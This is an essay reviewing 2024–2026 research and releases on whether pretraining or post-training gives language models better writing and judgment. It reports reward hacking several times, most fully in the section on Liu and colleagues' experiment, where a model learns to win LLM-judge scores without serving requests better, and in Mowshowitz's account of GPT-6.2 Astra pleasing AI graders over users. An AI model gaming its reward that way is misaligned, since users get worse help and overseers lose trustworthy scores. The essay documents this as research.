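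The studies disagree about which stage matters most. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found outputs strikingly similar right after supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible ways to continue a text, while Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO cut it by 25.6% and supervised fine-tuning by 14.9%. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend more on the recipe and the data than on the kind of training.

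*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) includes RL-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. On creative writing prompts, it kept about 100% of the base model's variety but won only about half of its quality comparisons, which the paper attributes to the lack of any reward for writing. As the transfer claim predicts, training on checkable rewards seems to have left the model's stories almost unchanged.

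Most people would rather have a chatbot that always writes a decent condolence letter than one that writes an excellent letter one time in twenty and usually a poor one. But training that narrows a model's range of outputs can remove the excellent letters along with the poor ones. A base model's variety is valuable if something can pick out its best attempts, and a learned reward is meant to do that.

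### Training a model to score stories

Reward models for chat improved answers to everyday requests in the experiments of Yin and colleagues, but those models learned from preferences between chatbot responses. A reward for fiction needs readers' preferences between stories. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The reward model reads one story at a time and gives it a score r. The predicted probability that readers prefer story A to story B is

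σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

and training minimises −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the story that readers chose has a score of 1.2 and the other has 0.2, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. Each update pushes the two scores apart, and pushes harder the more wrong the prediction was. Only differences between scores matter. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several stories for the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm makes the stories that beat the group's average more likely.

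In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of this kind on stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. They used upvotes as a stand-in for quality and tried to remove the obvious distortions. The winner of each pair had to have clearly more upvotes and to have been posted later, so that it couldn't have won by being online longer. They also balanced the lengths, because the winner had been the longer story in 65% of pairs. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

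The best reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed with the upvotes on 78% of the test pairs. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%, and small open models without special training agreed on 56% to 60%, where chance is 50%. When the team trained a smaller model on two much larger but more loosely filtered sets, of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, its accuracy levelled off at 65% and 70% respectively. Training a judge to write out its reasons before its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%, which fits Jan Leike's guess that reasoning doesn't help with some fuzzy tasks.

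It's much less clear that the reward model learned good taste in general. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used the reward model to pick the best and the worst. Crowd workers preferred the story it scored highest to the one it scored lowest only 56.4% of the time. This is partly because general readers agree with each other so little, but the gap between the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to see. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four of five other benchmarks, which mostly compare drafts of AI-written text, and 67% on the fifth. It probably learned a lot about what that forum likes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke.

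*Writing-Zero* uses a judge that criticises two texts together and scores each from 0 to 10. Its developers at Alibaba started with about 200,000 human preferences, of which 30,000 concerned writing, and kept the 10,000 clearest. They trained the judge briefly by imitation, then by reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward of 1 for scoring the preferred text higher and −1 for scoring it lower. A program can check the judge's scores against readers' recorded preferences, so the method that works for mathematics can also train a judge of fiction, even if it can't train the writer directly because stories have no answer key.

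The team then trained a 32-billion-parameter base model to write, without supervised fine-tuning. For each prompt, the algorithm picked one of the model's own responses at random as a temporary reference. Each response earned 1 if the judge consistently scored it above the reference and −1 otherwise, so the reference improved as the model did. Scores from a separate reward model rose steadily during training, and the trained model was more resistant to reward hacking than a copy trained on single scores. These results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they come from one learned judge assessing a model trained with another.

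### Outputs that win without being better

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, measured what happens when a model trains against a judge for a long time. They treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, a strong open model, as the true standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 responses, with some judges reasoning before they scored and others scoring immediately. Each small judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, while gpt-oss-120b graded the results independently.

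Judges that answered immediately led to ordinary reward hacking. Most of the models trained with them reached the top score of 9 from their own judge, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. The usual penalty for straying from the starting model didn't prevent it either, and neither did a checklist that gpt-oss-120b wrote for each request.

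Training with judges that reasoned taught the model to get high marks from judge models without meeting the requests any better. These judges had seemed to solve the problem because the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too. But those scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly, as one would expect if the model had found a rare trick and the reward had made it common. The researchers read more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

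The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that wasn't used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged the creative writing section of a newer version of Arena-Hard, this 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 89.6% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3. Judged by this benchmark alone, a small model had learned to write about as well as the leading models of 2025. Rewriting the judge's instructions to target the trick didn't help.

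Two other starting models didn't reach the same scores, so a long run doesn't always end this way. But the result is a serious problem for any claim about writing that relies on judge models alone. Agreement on a fixed test set, the measure behind the 78% in *LitBench*, was also a poor predictor of how training would turn out. The best fast judge and the best reasoning judge agreed almost equally well with gpt-oss-120b on such a set, at 87.8 and 89.3 out of 100, but training with them produced very different models.

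### Imitation through a reward

Training can avoid a judge's blind spots by computing rewards without a judge. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) start from a good reference answer to each request, as supervised fine-tuning does, but turn it into a set of checks. Before training, a language model lists the key points of the reference and the keywords that express each one, and writes small programs that test features of style such as length and formatting. During training, simple rules compute the whole reward.

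The content score for a key point is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that appears in the same order in both the reference and the model's reply (gaps are allowed), divided by the length of the longer keyword list. Suppose the reference reply to someone who has quarrelled with a brother uses the keywords "admit", "funeral" and "alone", and the model's reply uses "funeral" and then "admit". Only one keyword can match in order, so the score is 1 out of 3. The keywords make up only about 15% of the reference, and the model can write the rest freely.

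Jiang and colleagues compared this reward with plain imitation of the same 10,000 reference answers, which GPT-4o-mini had written. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model that scored 8.9 on Arena-Hard and 2.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Plain imitation raised the scores to 53.2 and 30.0, and the reference-based reward raised them to 54.9 and 33.6. Training with an ordinary reward model gave scores in between on both. So most of the improvement again came from learning to answer at all, and the choice of training method made little difference.

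The new reward helped most on two tests of following explicit instructions, where it beat imitation by 5.5 and 7.1 points, as expected, since keyword and formatting checks measure something close to instruction-following. These are general chat benchmarks, and a list of keywords probably couldn't distinguish a moving letter from a flat one that mentions the same things. The method makes imitation less resource-intensive and a little more flexible, but the model is still trained to imitate GPT-4o-mini's answers.

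### Changing the target during training

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, keep the judge but repeatedly change its criteria. They first tested whether a model can recognise better stories than it usually writes. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the one it judged best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen story to a typical one. The margin grew as the Qwen model had more stories to choose from, and it was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model.

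They then used the gap as a reward. A frozen copy of the model they are training acts as the judge, comparing the model's new stories two at a time on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. A story's reward is the share of the other stories it beats. Every 100 steps, the method adds a criterion, which gets half the weight while the older ones share the other half. In a group of eight, a story that beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion and an average of three on the older ones earns 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5 × 3/7 = 0.57.

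The 100-step interval comes from a measurement of overtraining. When Motwani and colleagues trained on one criterion for 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined. When they used a full checklist from the start and absolute scores, the training reward rose steadily, but the win rate against the original model levelled off after a few hundred steps. Changing the criteria during training kept the win rate rising beyond 1,000 steps. The order of the criteria made little difference.

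Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, against about 38% if each had chosen independently at that rate. This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, because Liu's result can't account for the annotators' preference. Judge models gave more mixed results. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model in 69% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.5 in 59%, and Claude's checklist score for the trained model was slightly lower than for the original.

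The same method improved health advice, which is closer to the open-ended requests people make. It raised the score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on a fixed checklist. Many of the criteria are nearly checkable, such as whether a reply lists a treatment's side effects, so the gain is probably weaker evidence of tact or wisdom.

Motwani and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, which gives a rough measure of how much the training helped. Before the training, the 4-billion-parameter model won 12.1% of its comparisons with the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model and 1.8% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Afterwards it won 40.0% and 27.9%. The training closed much of the gap, but the small model still lost to the 8-billion-parameter model, which had not received it. In Yin's chat experiments, by contrast, changing the post-training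 mattered far more than doubling the model's size.

### Learning the criteria from expert prose

A model's taste may be wrong, and one way to check it is against the prose of skilled human writers. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, removed a section from a well-written research paper, had a strong model write a replacement of similar length, and asked judge models which version was better. The judges preferred the model-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used a checklist generated by another model, they scored the model-written version higher every time.

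Li and colleagues blame the reward for models' poor prose. They argue that a reward based on ordinary annotators' judgments can't measure quality beyond what those annotators can recognise. They think standard reinforcement learning would be enough to train models to write at a superhuman level if the reward were higher for better prose.

To build such a reward, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for generating checklists to widen the score gap between expert human prose and current models' prose. The instructions had to do this through quality and avoid superficial giveaways. For research papers, 52 examples were enough. Early checklists rewarded coverage, which favoured sections that tried to include the whole paper and marked human authors down for sensible omissions. Later ones rewarded selection and economy. The learned checklists also favoured human papers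 over GPT-5.6 by a wider margin when the human papers were well written, which suggests that the checklists measure more than whether a human wrote the text.

A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained against the checklists. A much larger Qwen model judged its writing during training, and GPT-5.6 judged the final test. The scores below are scaled so that the human original gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
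|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a published story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

In blind comparisons with the untrained model, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. The samples are small, and the researchers were judging a system they had built.

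Training also produced clear signs of overfitting. After one round of training on paper sections, the model scored 11.0 on the checklists it had trained on, above the human authors. On a newly learned set it scored 7.0, while the untrained model scored 10.4. A second round of training fixed this. The paper scores in the table are each model's worst result over three sets of checklists. In the story task, which had only one round, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. The judge didn't penalize the longer sentences. Adding a reward computed by a small program from features such as sentence length brought the average down to about 20 without lowering the judge's score.

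### Where a judge model's taste comes from

A judge model's taste comes from pretraining and from human preference data. If most of it comes from the preference data, a learned reward is a second source of judgment, which casts doubt on the claim that judgment comes from pretraining. If the preference data mostly determine which of its existing standards the judge applies, the reward is a way to draw out judgment acquired in pretraining.

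The experiment by Motwani and colleagues is the best evidence that reinforcement learning draws out judgment a model already has. The judge was a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and the only outside help was a short list of criteria. Readers still preferred the trained model's stories by a wide margin, so the model must have been able to recognise better stories before it could reliably write them. The trained model's win rate over the original also rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion, so larger models seem to have more judgment to draw out.

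But the starting model had already been through post-training, so some of its taste may have come from human preferences. A cleaner test would use a base model with no post-training as the judge, and none of these experiments did that.

*LitBench* seems to be weak evidence that learned rewards are a second source of judgment. An off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with Reddit's readers on 58% of pairs, and training a Llama reward model of the same size on 43,827 comparisons raised agreement to 78%, above much larger judges. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so the training set holds fewer than 44,000 bits about readers' preferences. That seems far too little to teach a model what makes fiction work, but plenty to teach one that already knows a good deal about fiction what a particular audience enjoys. The reward model's poor results elsewhere fit this reading.

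Pretraining already includes the kind of expert prose used in Li's experiments, such as published papers and public-domain novels. The new information was the label, which marked these passages as better than what the model writes. The judge reversed its verdict when given a better checklist, with no change to its parameters, so it must already have been able to recognise the qualities the checklist named. Some weaker judges could not. Given the same kind of checklist, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge still ranked a model's stories and encyclopedia articles above the human originals, while stronger judges favoured the originals.

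Li's 27-billion-parameter model outscored every frontier model on the story task, which is the strongest evidence against this reading. If independent readers confirm the result, a better reward would have made up for a lot of pretraining. Even then, a defender of the source claim could reply that the frontier models haven't had the same training. On the Wikipedia task, however, the trained model stayed far behind GPT-5.6. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge was too weak. Another likely reason is that the model had to write each section from only a title and a heading, so it needed facts that no checklist could supply.

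A reward would be a second source of judgment in a stronger sense if it carried information that pretraining text mostly lacks. The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on measured changes of opinion is more likely to do this than any of the judges of fiction, because few texts record how much an argument changed a reader's opinion.

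## Larger models compared with reasoning models after release

Hackenburg and colleagues could give many base models identical post-training because the models were open. Nobody outside the companies can do this with the largest commercial models, which are released as finished products. Companies usually change the pretraining, the post-training and the price between releases, so comparing two products is an uncontrolled experiment. These comparisons are still useful because they involve far more pretraining than academic groups can pay for, and many of the judges are ordinary users with their own requests.

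Two OpenAI releases come fairly close to changing pretraining scale and reinforcement learning separately. For o1-preview, released in September 2024, OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, it scaled up pretraining and left out the reasoning training. It compared both with GPT-4o, its standard chat model, but had updated GPT-4o between the two tests.

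### o1-preview and personal writing

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which human trainers compared anonymous responses from o1-preview and GPT-4o to the same difficult open-ended prompts and voted for the one they preferred. They chose o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for "some natural language tasks". One of these was personal writing, where the trainers preferred GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article.

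The exam scores were very different. On a single attempt, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the 2024 AIME problems and GPT-4o solved 9.3%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1-preview scored 89.4% in physics, up from GPT-4o's 59.5%, but only 65.9% in biology, up from 61.6%. GPT-4o's scores in the two subjects were similar, so the gain seems to shrink as questions depend less on calculation. There was no gain in personal writing, as expected under the transfer claim.

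But OpenAI called o1-preview an early version and was still working to make it as easy to use as its other models. The trainers may have been reacting to an unfinished product, so the test is weak evidence of how well a reasoning model would write after the usual polishing. Early votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare responses from two anonymous models, also suggested that the o1 models were strong in mathematics and programming. The votes were few, however, with The Decoder counting just under 3,000 for each of the two o1 models.

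Another result from the same release favors reasoning. Deciding whether a request is dangerous takes some judgment, and OpenAI taught o1-preview its safety rules along with how to reason about them. On a set of difficult harmful requests, safe responses rose from 71.4% with GPT-4o to 93.4% with o1-preview. The rate of answering harmless requests that only sound dangerous also rose, from 92.4% to 97.6%. Since o1-preview improved on both, it must have been distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, not just refusing more often. So a chain of thought can help with a judgment call when the developer has written down the criteria and trained the model to apply them, but there are no such criteria for a task like writing a letter to an estranged brother.

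### GPT-4.5's scores

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who tried GPT-4.5 before its release, wrote that it had ten times the pretraining computation of GPT-4 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), pretraining gives a model broader knowledge and better intuition, while reasoning training teaches it to handle complex scientific and logical problems.

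The company's results, in per cent, fit that division fairly well. The last column is o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
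| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance software jobs) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

The small reasoning model did far better in mathematics but far worse on tests of knowledge. It was the best at fixing software but, surprisingly, came last on freelance jobs. Freelance work may depend more on understanding what a client wants or on knowing about commercial software, but the scores can't separate these two explanations.

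Pretraining also improved skills whose results a program can check. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, but its AIME score was about four times GPT-4o's. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, pointed out that earlier tenfold increases in training computation had usually added about 10 points on the science questions and 20 on a mathematics benchmark. GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 18 points in science and 27 on the AIME, so its gains matched or exceeded the trend, though people weren't impressed. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, thought o1's better results on most problems meant that pretraining was not the best use of computation in 2025. He expected pretraining to become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

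### How much better testers found it

OpenAI's human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8% of creative queries, 63.2% of professional queries and 57.0% of everyday queries, if the percentages are matched to categories as in DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*. The largest gain was in professional queries, where the model's wider knowledge probably helped. If extra pretraining mainly improved taste, the largest gain should have been in creative work.

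These margins are easier to interpret on the Elo scale used in chess, which converts win rates into rating points. A win rate of 63.2% corresponds to a lead of about 94 points, and 57% to a lead of about 49. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who writes about AI, noted that the original GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 only about 70% of the time, a lead of about 147 points, and most people regarded that as a big step.

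Win rates also understate improvement when many prompts are easy. If half the prompts were so easy that both models answered them equally well and testers chose at random, a 57% win rate overall would mean a 64% win rate on the other half. For this reason, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On GPT-4.5*, wanted the test repeated with an "about the same" option.

Even so, better post-training has produced wider margins than GPT-4.5's 56.8% on creative queries. Motwani and colleagues' small model won 70.5% of the annotators' comparisons with its earlier version. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the readers and prompts were different and a small model has more room to improve. But the wider margin makes it hard to treat GPT-4.5's result as evidence that scale matters more than anything else.

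OpenAI illustrated GPT-4.5's emotional intelligence with its reply to someone who had failed a test. GPT-4.5 wrote a few sympathetic sentences and asked whether the person wanted to talk about it or would prefer a distraction. The response shown for comparison was a numbered list of six suggestions, beginning with an analysis of what went wrong. Most people would prefer the first reply, but a smaller model can write one like it, and it produces the list because its post-training favoured lists. So the example mostly shows a better choice of response type, which a reward model can teach.

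### Taste or a small gain

Many who liked GPT-4.5 talked about its taste. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised its advice and said it was the first model that felt like "talking to a thoughtful person". Mowshowitz collected dozens of other reactions, in which testers spoke of "big model smell", called it the first model that could really write, and found it funnier than its predecessors. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the model improved only on aesthetics, which he considered about the hardest thing to improve, and expected it to be amazing once OpenAI combined it with reasoning. Mowshowitz credited it with better verbal intelligence, more detailed knowledge and better taste, but advised against using it for code or for problems that need reasoning.

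Sceptics take the same talk of taste as an admission that the gain was small. Nobody needed refined taste to see that o1 was better at mathematics. If only discerning people can see an improvement, they argue, it is either slight or imaginary, and anyone who fails to see it can be dismissed as undiscerning. One commenter in Mowshowitz's collection called this way of talking supremely arrogant. Mowshowitz, who thought the improvement was real, conceded the logical problem that "taste" can come to mean whatever people with taste prefer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model mostly a "nothing burger" on the day of its release, probably too early to have used it much.

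In a poll, Karpathy posted five prompts chosen to bring out creativity and humour, each with two unlabelled responses, one from GPT-4.5 and one from GPT-4o, and asked people which they preferred. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* reports that GPT-4.5 got 56% of the votes on the first prompt and 43%, 35%, 35% and 36% on the others, an average of 41%. Karpathy offered several explanations, including that people with poor taste had swamped the poll, that he and other admirers of GPT-4.5 were imagining things, and that five examples were too few. Mowshowitz took the test and preferred GPT-4.5's response in only two of the five pairs, although he thought both responses were bad in the other three.

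The explanation about poor taste has some support. In Chakrabarty's experiment, general readers didn't share the trained writers' dislike of chatbot prose, so a poll of the public could easily miss an improvement that writers would see. But those writers judged unlabelled passages, whereas GPT-4.5's admirers knew which model they were using. Mowshowitz failed the blind test after praising the model's taste, which suggests that knowing the model influences judgment. A blind comparison by trained writers would have been much better evidence than either the poll or the praise.

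Coherence over a long piece is a separate skill. The writer Eleanor Konik asked GPT-4.5 and o1-pro, a reasoning model, to outline a 50-chapter book, and found that o1-pro did well but GPT-4.5 fell short. Mowshowitz suggested using a reasoning model for the outline and GPT-4.5 for the text. If this is right, tasks like writing a novel draw on both kinds of training, and a single verdict on which model "writes better" hides their different strengths.

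### Other explanations for the difference

GPT-4.5 had new post-training as well as ten times the computation. In the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI (2025) credited new post-training techniques, which used data from smaller models, with improving "steerability, understanding of nuance, and natural conversation". Admirers attributed almost exactly these qualities to the model's size. One of Mowshowitz's commenters guessed that whatever magic people detected came from reinforcement learning rather than scaling, and thought GPT-4.5's creative samples were better than GPT-4o's but worse than those of Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. Comparing GPT-4.5 with a version given GPT-4o's post-training would separate the two causes, but OpenAI has not published such a version.

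The difference in post-training could also have worked against GPT-4.5. OpenAI had been tuning GPT-4o for many months, and one critic thought the company hadn't had time to do the same for GPT-4.5, which felt more like raw material than a finished product. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4o had the problem, because it had lost something through so much tuning for practical use. On either view, the testers were comparing a lightly tuned large model with a heavily tuned smaller one.

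GPT-4.5's price affected who used it and what they expected of it. Developers paid $150 per million output tokens, fifteen times the price of GPT-4o, and in ChatGPT the model was at first available only to people who paid $200 a month. Some reviewers found the improvement disappointing for the price. Comparing improvement with price is a sensible way to choose a product, but it doesn't show whether pretraining improves judgment.

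OpenAI also told people what to look for. In the announcement, Altman warned that the model wouldn't do especially well on benchmarks and said it had "a magic to it" that he hadn't felt before. Testers who have read this will look for charm in the responses, or for its absence if they are sceptical. Altman later said that people had written to the company with unusual passion asking it never to withdraw the model. Their attachment was evidently real, but it doesn't show which part of the training produced the qualities they liked.

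### The lead on Chatbot Arena

Arena votes avoid the problem of expectations because voters don't know which models they are comparing. Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported strong results for GPT-4.5 soon after its release in several categories, including creative writing. Grok-3, a new model from xAI, tied for first place in creative writing. The Arena results are better evidence for GPT-4.5 than Karpathy's five examples.

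By April 2025, GPT-4.5 had lost its lead. An updated GPT-4o had passed or matched it in most categories and was level with it in creative writing, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Can the Updated GPT-4o Really Beat GPT-4.5?*. Since the January version, GPT-4o had risen from fifth to first in coding and from fourteenth to second in mathematics. If OpenAI changed only the post-training, as the unchanged name suggests, then about two months of that work improved the model roughly as much, in voters' judgment, as the extra pretraining did. Hackenburg and colleagues' results on persuasion point the same way.

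Votes can mislead. Karpathy complained that companies had begun to overfit to the Arena, even training models on its rankings, so some of GPT-4o's rise may have come from learning what voters like. The source claim could also be true despite the result. Developers often train a small model on a large one's responses, and several commentators expected OpenAI to use GPT-4.5 this way. If the updated GPT-4o learned from GPT-4.5's responses, its better writing came through post-training but originated in GPT-4.5's pretraining. A developer would still have needed to build the large model once, but not to serve it to users.

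### A test that follows model size

These comparisons would be easier to interpret with a test whose scores rose with model size and barely changed with post-training. Researchers could then estimate the size of a new release from its score, even if its developer kept the size secret, and check whether its essays and advice were as good as that size would predict.

The obvious test of a larger model's advantage is a very large set of easy questions about obscure subjects, which one of Mowshowitz's commenters proposed as the best way to show GPT-4.5's strengths. A model can't work out the name of a minor official by thinking harder. It has to have stored the name in pretraining, and a model with more parameters can store more such facts. Reinforcement learning with a checker also provides far too little information to teach them in large numbers.

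SimpleQA is already close to such a test. The small reasoning model scored 15% on it and 87.3% in mathematics, so the score doesn't simply follow reasoning ability. GPT-4.5's gain also seems to come from greater knowledge. It answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, so it declined almost none, as did GPT-4o, and it made fewer mistakes because it knew more.

But post-training can also affect the score. The reasoning model o1 scored 47% on SimpleQA against GPT-4o's 38.2%, and 55% against 28% on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people. Either o1 was a larger model than GPT-4o or a chain of thought helps a model retrieve facts that it can't recall immediately. GPT-4.5 scored 78% on PersonQA but made false claims about as often as o1 (19% of the time, against 20%), probably because o1 declined more questions, a habit that post-training can teach. A good test of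 size would therefore count only right answers, allow no web search, and compare reasoning models with one another.

It would also test knowledge rather than judgment. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the knowledge score rose by 24 points, while testers preferred GPT-4.5 on only about 57% of creative queries. The two numbers are in different units, but they show that a large improvement in knowledge can come with a modest one in writing.

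Scale may help even less with judging other people's writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 21 models on 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese, asking which text readers had preferred. Models with 27 billion parameters were not consistently better than models with 8 billion, and reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, had no advantage over ordinary ones. However, reward models that used intermediate reasoning did 29 percentage points better than those that matched patterns directly. Fein and colleagues had found the opposite for a judge of stories, so the benefit probably depends on how developers train the judge.

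A direct test of taste would be harder to protect from cheating than a test of facts. Mowshowitz could roughly imagine one that captured what GPT-4.5 did better, but saw no way to stop developers from training towards it once they knew how it worked. Cheating on a test of obscure facts would require teaching the model an enormous number of them, while a test of style might take only a few thousand examples, judging by how little text Chakrabarty and colleagues needed to change GPT-4o's prose.

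### Writing in the models of 2026

OpenAI's next major release, GPT-5, was a reasoning system. In August 2025, Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* described it as clearly better than the company's earlier models at both creative writing and coding. Reasoning training and better writing can evidently occur in the same model, although GPT-5 must also have had a great deal of other training.

Writing then got worse. At a developer meeting in January 2026, Altman said of the writing in GPT-5.2, "I think we just screwed that up", and promised that later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5 had. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reported that the company had chosen to concentrate on technical abilities. Altman was still using GPT-4.5 as the standard almost a year after its release, so someone who thinks pretraining scale is a source of judgment can argue that GPT-4.5's extra pretraining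 gave it an advantage that months of reinforcement learning hadn't matched.

Altman himself attributed the decline to where the company had put its effort, though, and the promised fix was a later version in the same series, not a larger model. His admission is good evidence that writing can decline while mathematics and coding improve, but weak evidence about the cause, since a company that neglects writing may get bad writing whatever the size of its model. The decline also wasn't obvious on every measure. LLM Stats' *Best AI for Writing in 2026*, which combines blind votes with benchmark scores for coherence, tone and following instructions, ranked GPT-5.2 in the top ten of 68 models. Claude Opus 4.6 came first, and a reasoning model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking, was a close second.

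Users began to talk about model size again in the second half of 2026. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) wrote in *Fable is very good* that Anthropic's Claude Fable gave a sense of "incredible mass", along with nimbleness and grace. Sloan was using it to write code, so the impression isn't evidence about its prose, but it is much like the "big model smell" of GPT-4.5.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got similar praise for more relevant reasons. Shumer (2026), in *My GPT-6 Astra Review*, called it "clearly a big model" and thought this made it much better at understanding what people intend, dealing with ambiguity and making decisions. Shumer also liked its plain English, which many recent models lacked. *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable* describes writing and consulting work from Astra that the reviewers wanted to keep, though the model also tended to add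 text nobody had asked for. Sudowrite, which sells software for novelists, said more cautiously in its announcement *New AI Model* (2026) that Astra's prose sounded "a bit more human" than that of earlier GPT models, and that the company still had a lot to learn about how Astra handled long fiction.

None of these reviewers compared responses blind, and Sudowrite was advertising a new feature. The reviewers also inferred the model's size from its behaviour. If a reviewer concludes that a model is large because it handles ambiguity well, its handling of ambiguity can't be evidence that size was the cause.

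Opinion of the next version was much worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote in November that GPT-6.2 Astra had very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted, an ability Shumer had praised in GPT-6 Astra less than three months earlier. Mowshowitz reported that most users' feedback was negative, and Altman acknowledged that the company still had work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

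The small step in the version number suggests that the two versions share most of their pretraining. If so, post-training probably accounts for most of the change, and it can spoil a large model's judgment about people fairly quickly. Mowshowitz also thought GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when that didn't match the user's intent. Liu and colleagues had seen the same behavior in a far smaller model, so a larger base model does not seem to prevent it.

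Real work is a stricter test than reviews. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general ability. Both models had already passed most of the tests that have answer keys, so their remaining failures probably involve judgment more than calculation, though some could also come from not knowing enough about the organisation.

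## How fast pretraining has improved since 2022

Reviewers who attributed a model's good judgment to its size were usually guessing at the size. The leading companies rarely published any measure of their base models, so arguments about whether pretraining had slowed relied on leaks, prices and impressions. In late 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published the pretraining loss of their models over several years. OpenAI's figures show very little improvement for almost three years, then rapid improvement in 2026.

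### What log-perplexity measures

Developers compare base models by measuring log-perplexity on text that the models did not see in training. Log-perplexity is the average negative log of the probability that a model assigns to each actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that average, but people often use "perplexity" for both quantities.

GPT-4's log-perplexity on OpenAI's test was about 0.91. Since e^−0.91 is about 0.40, the model gave the typical next token a probability of about 40%. By late 2026, a newer OpenAI model had reached about 0.76, or 47%. Because probabilities multiply along a text, this difference of 0.15 per token means that the newer model gives a 100-token passage e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 gives it.

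Few real tokens resemble the typical one. In a computer program, many tokens are almost certain, such as the bracket that closes an expression, while others are hard to predict without some understanding of what the programmer was trying to do. Suppose a model gives half of the tokens a probability of 99%. If its loss is 0.91, it must give the other half about 16%. If the loss then falls to 0.76 entirely because the model predicts the hard tokens better, their probability rises to about 22%.

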